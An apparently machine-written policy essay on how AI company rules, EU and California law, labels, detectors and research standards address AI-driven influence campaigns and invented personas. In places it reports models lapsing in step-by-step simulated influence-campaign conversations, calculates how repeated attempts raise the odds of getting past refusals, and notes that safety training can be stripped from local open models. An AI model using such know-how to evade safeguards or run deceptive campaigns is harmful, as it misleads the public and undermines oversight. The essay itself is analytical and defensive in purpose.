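### What AI companies prohibit

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". They also prohibit "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". Demobilization means discouraging people from voting.

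OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines "political campaigning" narrowly, as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign worker may use ChatGPT to brainstorm slogans or draft a speech that a person will give. Nobody may use it to write campaign emails or comments in bulk, or to tailor messages to groups of voters. The policy also bans "fake endorsements, fake testimonials, fake voter letters, fake comments". OpenAI says it set these limits to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI.

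Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which took effect on 12 November, has a new section on deceptive campaigns. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the company already prohibited them, but in rules scattered across several sections. The new section bans using fake personas, accounts, media outlets or organisations to mislead people about who is behind a message, "how widely a view is held" or whether they are talking to a human. It also bans hiding who sponsors a message, which was the main deception in the Russian-run think tank, and planting misleading content for AI systems to draw on, as the Pravda network seems to do.

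OpenAI and Anthropic treat honest campaigning differently. If a farmers' union wanted to send 5,000 personalised emails supporting a carbon tax in a referendum, under its own name and with accurate claims, OpenAI would prohibit it, but Anthropic's rules on deception would not. Anthropic said it loosened its broad restrictions on campaign content in 2025 after users complained that they got in the way of policy research and political writing. The new policy also drops its blanket ban on personalised vote targeting, according to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026).

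The experiments give some support to Anthropic's approach, since personalisation added little to persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. But a rule about scale is easier to enforce, because OpenAI can see that a user wants 5,000 emails, while Anthropic may have no way to tell whether the union exists.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) also covers deception. According to Search Engine Journal, the policy prohibits impersonation without disclosure and misleading claims of expertise. The invented trauma counsellor on r/ChangeMyView would probably have broken both rules.

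### What refusals and account bans achieve

Companies enforce these rules partly by training models to refuse. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes tests of two models on 600 requests about elections, half of them harmful and half legitimate. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Sonnet 4.6 to all but one (99.8%). Both models did worse in simulated conversations that worked towards an influence campaign step by step, as a real operator might. Opus responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 90%.

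A 6% failure rate becomes a bigger problem with repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, an operator who started 20 such conversations with Opus would have a 71% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.94²⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and 20 suspicious conversations also give Anthropic 20 chances to detect the account through monitoring. The 90% and 94% figures do not include the effect of this monitoring.

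Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run a campaign without human prompting. With their usual training and safeguards, the latest models refused nearly every task. When the company removed the safeguards to measure the models' underlying ability, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks. Anthropic thinks both would still have needed a lot of human direction. But the tests were in April, and the company has released more capable models since, so refusals probably matter more now.

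When refusals fail and a company notices, it can close the accounts, but this does not necessarily end the campaign. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian campaign that returned a year after the company exposed it. The operators were again trying to use OpenAI's models, and they also made videos with other companies' tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that people behind a campaign of this kind had ChatGPT write prompts apparently meant for other models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) says investigators should expect operators to use different models at different stages.

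A ban therefore delays operators somewhat, and the investigation behind it can expose accounts elsewhere. The benefit is hard to measure because many of the campaigns were reaching few people before they were banned. For example, OpenAI found that a group of accounts it called "Tech and Tariffs" had stayed on one platform, and it found no evidence that the group's content had spread further.

Account bans don't affect people who run open models on their own computers. In a study with a harmless purpose, Bang and colleagues used both a hosted model and an open one. They used GPT-6.1-Sol through OpenAI's software, so the company received every persona prompt. For Qwen3.8-27B, they used a compressed copy that stores most of its 27 billion parameters in four bits each. The copy takes up about 13.5 gigabytes, small enough for a single high-end graphics card. Someone with such a copy doesn't need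 an account with Qwen's developer and need not send it any prompts. They can also remove the model's safety training, as Ku and colleagues did for their Taiwanese survey experiment. A licence can still prohibit deception, but the developer has to discover a violation before it can enforce the licence.

### Disclosure rules in the European Union

European law puts duties on publishers and sponsors as well as AI developers. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, people and organisations that use AI professionally to write text informing the public about matters of public interest must disclose that the text is artificial. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. The duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it.

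The exception makes sense for a newspaper that uses AI to draft a report and then checks it. But the duty to label has little to do with false identity. If a European site had published an AI-written article under the name of Ervin B. Hoskins, the invented American journalist, after its editor reviewed it, the article might not have needed a label.

The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025, deals more directly with hidden sponsors. Political advertisements must carry a label that identifies the sponsor, and the publisher must provide details such as the amount spent. These rules apply whether a person or a model wrote the message. The regulation covers attempts to influence legislation as well as elections, but not opinions that people express in a personal capacity. A firm paid to post as a hundred invented farmers who support a carbon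 tax would probably have to reveal its client.

Someone who invents a farmer to hide a sponsor will not add a label that reveals the deception. A fine may deter a consultancy with an office in Brussels, but it does little to deter a contractor in Russia or Iran. Labels could even help such a contractor, because if honest writers label their AI text, readers may start to assume that a person wrote any text without a label.

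### California's law on public comments

State Senator Christopher Cabaldon, who asked how officials can still know what matters to the public, wrote California's SB 1159 in response to disputes like the one over the gas heater rules. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for bills signed in 2026.

GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which amends California's laws on public records, legislative records, state and local meetings, administrative procedure, environmental review and the coast so that "person" and similar terms do not include AI systems or robots. The act also forbids knowingly using AI to give the false impression that a human has attended a government agency's meeting, sent it information or otherwise dealt with it. The section containing this ban sets no penalty.

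In *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), Newsom's office says the law makes clear that comments at local government meetings must come from real people, not AI bots. This summary omits that the law also covers state agencies and records requests. The law explicitly allows people to use AI to write their comments if the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person", though the summary could suggest otherwise.

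The new ban would apply to anyone who uses AI to send a letter in a neighbour's name without permission or to write as an invented resident. It would not apply to the same letters written by hand or with an ordinary form-letter program, although other laws might. This limit matters because CiviClick denies using AI in the campaign against the gas heater rules, and nobody has shown otherwise. If the same comments arrived next year, a prosecutor would have to prove that they were false and that someone had knowingly used AI to misrepresent who sent them.

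Supporters of the bill treated both points as largely settled. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) quotes a coalition of local governments that described the 20,000 emails as AI-generated and claimed that "many" people had disowned theirs, though the air district had heard from three such people.

The committee also noted in its analysis that no government agency currently treats AI systems as people, so it is "not entirely clear what effect this bill will have". The committee proposed adding the ban on false representation, which seems likely to have more practical effect than the change to the definitions. An older California law prohibits using bots that hide their artificial identity, but only to sell something or influence a vote in an election, so it does not cover a comment to an air regulator.

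SB 1159 lets agencies check for AI with tools that developers must provide under the state's AI Transparency Act, but these tools may be of little use for written comments. When the Act took effect in August 2026, TechInformed reported that it covered companies whose systems generate text, but that its duties applied only to images, video and audio. Newsom signed SB 1000, which changes the Act, on the same day as SB 1159 (CalMatters, 2026). According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000*, each tool checks whether content came from its own developer's system. Even if the tools covered text, an official would have to check a comment with each company's tool in turn, and negative results would not rule out a model that none of them covers.

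### What a label changes for readers

Accurately labeling a message as AI-written may not make it less persuasive. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of people who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on their opinions, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

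The AI label described the model as an expert, which may have offset some readers' distrust of AI, so a plainer label might have had more effect. But in the experiments described by Stanford, people were more open to opposing arguments they believed came from AI. This suggests that a label could also make a message more persuasive to people who disagree with it.

Information about a source's motives may matter more to readers than whether AI wrote the text. Warning people that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it less persuasive. If that result applies to written messages, telling readers that an oil company paid for a comment could affect them more than telling them that AI wrote it. That would be a reason to prefer rules about sponsors, such as the EU's, to rules about AI authorship.

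None of these experiments tested the most important label for persona text, "This speaker is invented." Readers who saw it would know to disregard the barley farmer's testimony, even if they still found her argument convincing. The label "Written with AI" leaves open whether she exists, because a real farmer might have used a model to write her comment. Researchers could put each label on the same statement and compare the effects.

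### Judging texts and looking for networks

If nobody discloses that a language model was used, officials and moderators have to look for other evidence. Bai and colleagues found that people are poor at recognising machine-written text, and detection software can also make serious mistakes. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang and colleagues (2023) report that seven detectors wrongly classified an average of 61.3% of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. That figure is three years old and a poor guide to current detectors, but a 50-word comment still gives any detector little text to analyse.

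A more basic problem is that these programs detect AI writing rather than invented people. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 comments, 500 of them from invented residents, and a fifth of the real commenters used AI to write theirs. The detector flags 90% of AI-written comments and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

| Who sent the comments | Comments | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Invented residents | 500 | 450 |
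| Real people who used AI | 1,900 | 1,710 |
| Real people who wrote without AI | 7,600 | 152 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,312 |

Only 19% of the flagged comments come from invented residents. If the agency threw out everything the detector flagged, it would lose the views of 1,862 real people. A better detector would hardly help, because even a perfect one would flag 2,400 comments, 79% of them from real people.

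Many of those people may have had good reasons to use AI, such as a disability or limited English. The First Amendment Coalition, which opposed SB 1159, also feared that an agency could label someone an AI system to justify ignoring their comment or records request. Oakland Privacy, another opponent, pointed out that Californians may comment at local meetings under an alias. A commenter accused of being a bot might have to give up that right to prove that they are a real person. The final law protects people who use AI for their own comments, but it leaves the meaning of "ordinary participation" open to argument.

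Looking for coordinated behaviour avoids some of these problems. Investigators can check whether accounts share devices, appeared at the same time or always post together. A hundred accounts that one person secretly controls are deceptive even if that person wrote every word. Schroeder and colleagues also recommend continuous monitoring for this coordination.

There is less evidence about how often this method makes mistakes. Reddit hid 21 of the Zurich team's 34 accounts (62%), but this is a single case, and it is unclear which signals exposed them. The figure also doesn't measure how many genuine accounts Reddit hides by mistake. Genuine campaigns are coordinated too. If a farmers' union asks its members to send the same letter on the same evening, their comments may look like one operator's work. Oakland Privacy pointed out that bulk emails from advocacy groups can number in the millions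 and still be legitimate.

Coordination is therefore a better reason to investigate comments than to delete them. An agency that finds a suspicious group of comments can contact some of the supposed senders and ask the organiser how it obtained their consent. This takes longer than running a detector, and many people will not reply, but it addresses whether the senders consented, which is what the agency needs to know.

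### Standards for researchers and pollsters

Publishers of simulated polls could avoid much of the confusion by stating clearly that no people answered the questions. AAPOR's code of ethics already requires members to disclose basic facts about their surveys, including who paid for them, how the data were collected and whom the results are meant to represent. Anyone who followed the code honestly would have to report that a simulated poll had no human respondents. But the code does not bind companies outside AAPOR, and a dishonest pollster can lie, as Wedgewood did.

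The placement of a disclosure also matters, as Heartland Forward's press release showed. A useful standard would require the word "simulated" beside the percentages, where a journalist copying the numbers is likely to see it.

In field studies, the main safeguard is an ethics board's judgement about consent. American federal rules allow a board to waive consent if a study poses no more than minimal risk, could not practicably be done without the waiver, and does not harm participants' rights and welfare. Studies that depend on secrecy often meet the second condition easily, so much of the argument will be about risk and participants' rights and welfare. A board could reasonably approve some covert studies that use harmless text but reject one whose invented speakers claim to have survived rape.

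Company policies are now another obstacle to such research. OpenAI prohibits users from inferring people's sensitive attributes, as the Zurich team did to personalise its comments, and allows exceptions only case by case. Anthropic bans using Claude to convince people that they are talking to a human, and exempts clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction but not research. Read literally, the ban covers both AI survey agents and experiments in which consenting participants talk to a chatbot that claims to be human and learn the truth afterwards. Researchers could use an open model instead, but their results might not apply to the commercial models that most people use.

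Researchers also have to decide what to release. In September 2026, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues excluded targeted political persuasion from the intended uses of POLI-SHIFT, the dataset that contains their user profiles and politically loaded versions of questions. Some versions differ only in a contested term, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". Changing the term reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open models and 4.2% for closed ones. Other versions build in an assumption, for example that immigration puts pressure on public services.

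Releasing this dataset probably poses little risk. A campaigner might find such wordings useful, but the study shows how they affect models, not voters. They would also be easy to recreate, since a language model suggested the contested terms and the researchers then reviewed them.

The exclusion shows honest users what the researchers consider acceptable and might give a university or journal grounds to object to a project that ignores it, but it cannot stop anyone from misusing the data. If the researchers made it a condition of a licence, they could take legal action against anyone they caught breaking it, though an anonymous operator would have little to fear with or without such a licence.

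Restricting access is more effective. Researchers can ask applicants who they are and what they plan to do, or hold back the most dangerous parts. Hackenburg and colleagues kept their raw conversations private, and Westwood withheld the scripts that submit his agent's survey answers. Outsiders therefore cannot fully check the work, which has already added to the dispute over what Westwood showed. The POLI-SHIFT researchers promise a public link to their code and data once their paper is accepted. That seems reasonable for a set of reworded survey questions, but a reward model trained to pick the most persuasive reply would need tighter control.
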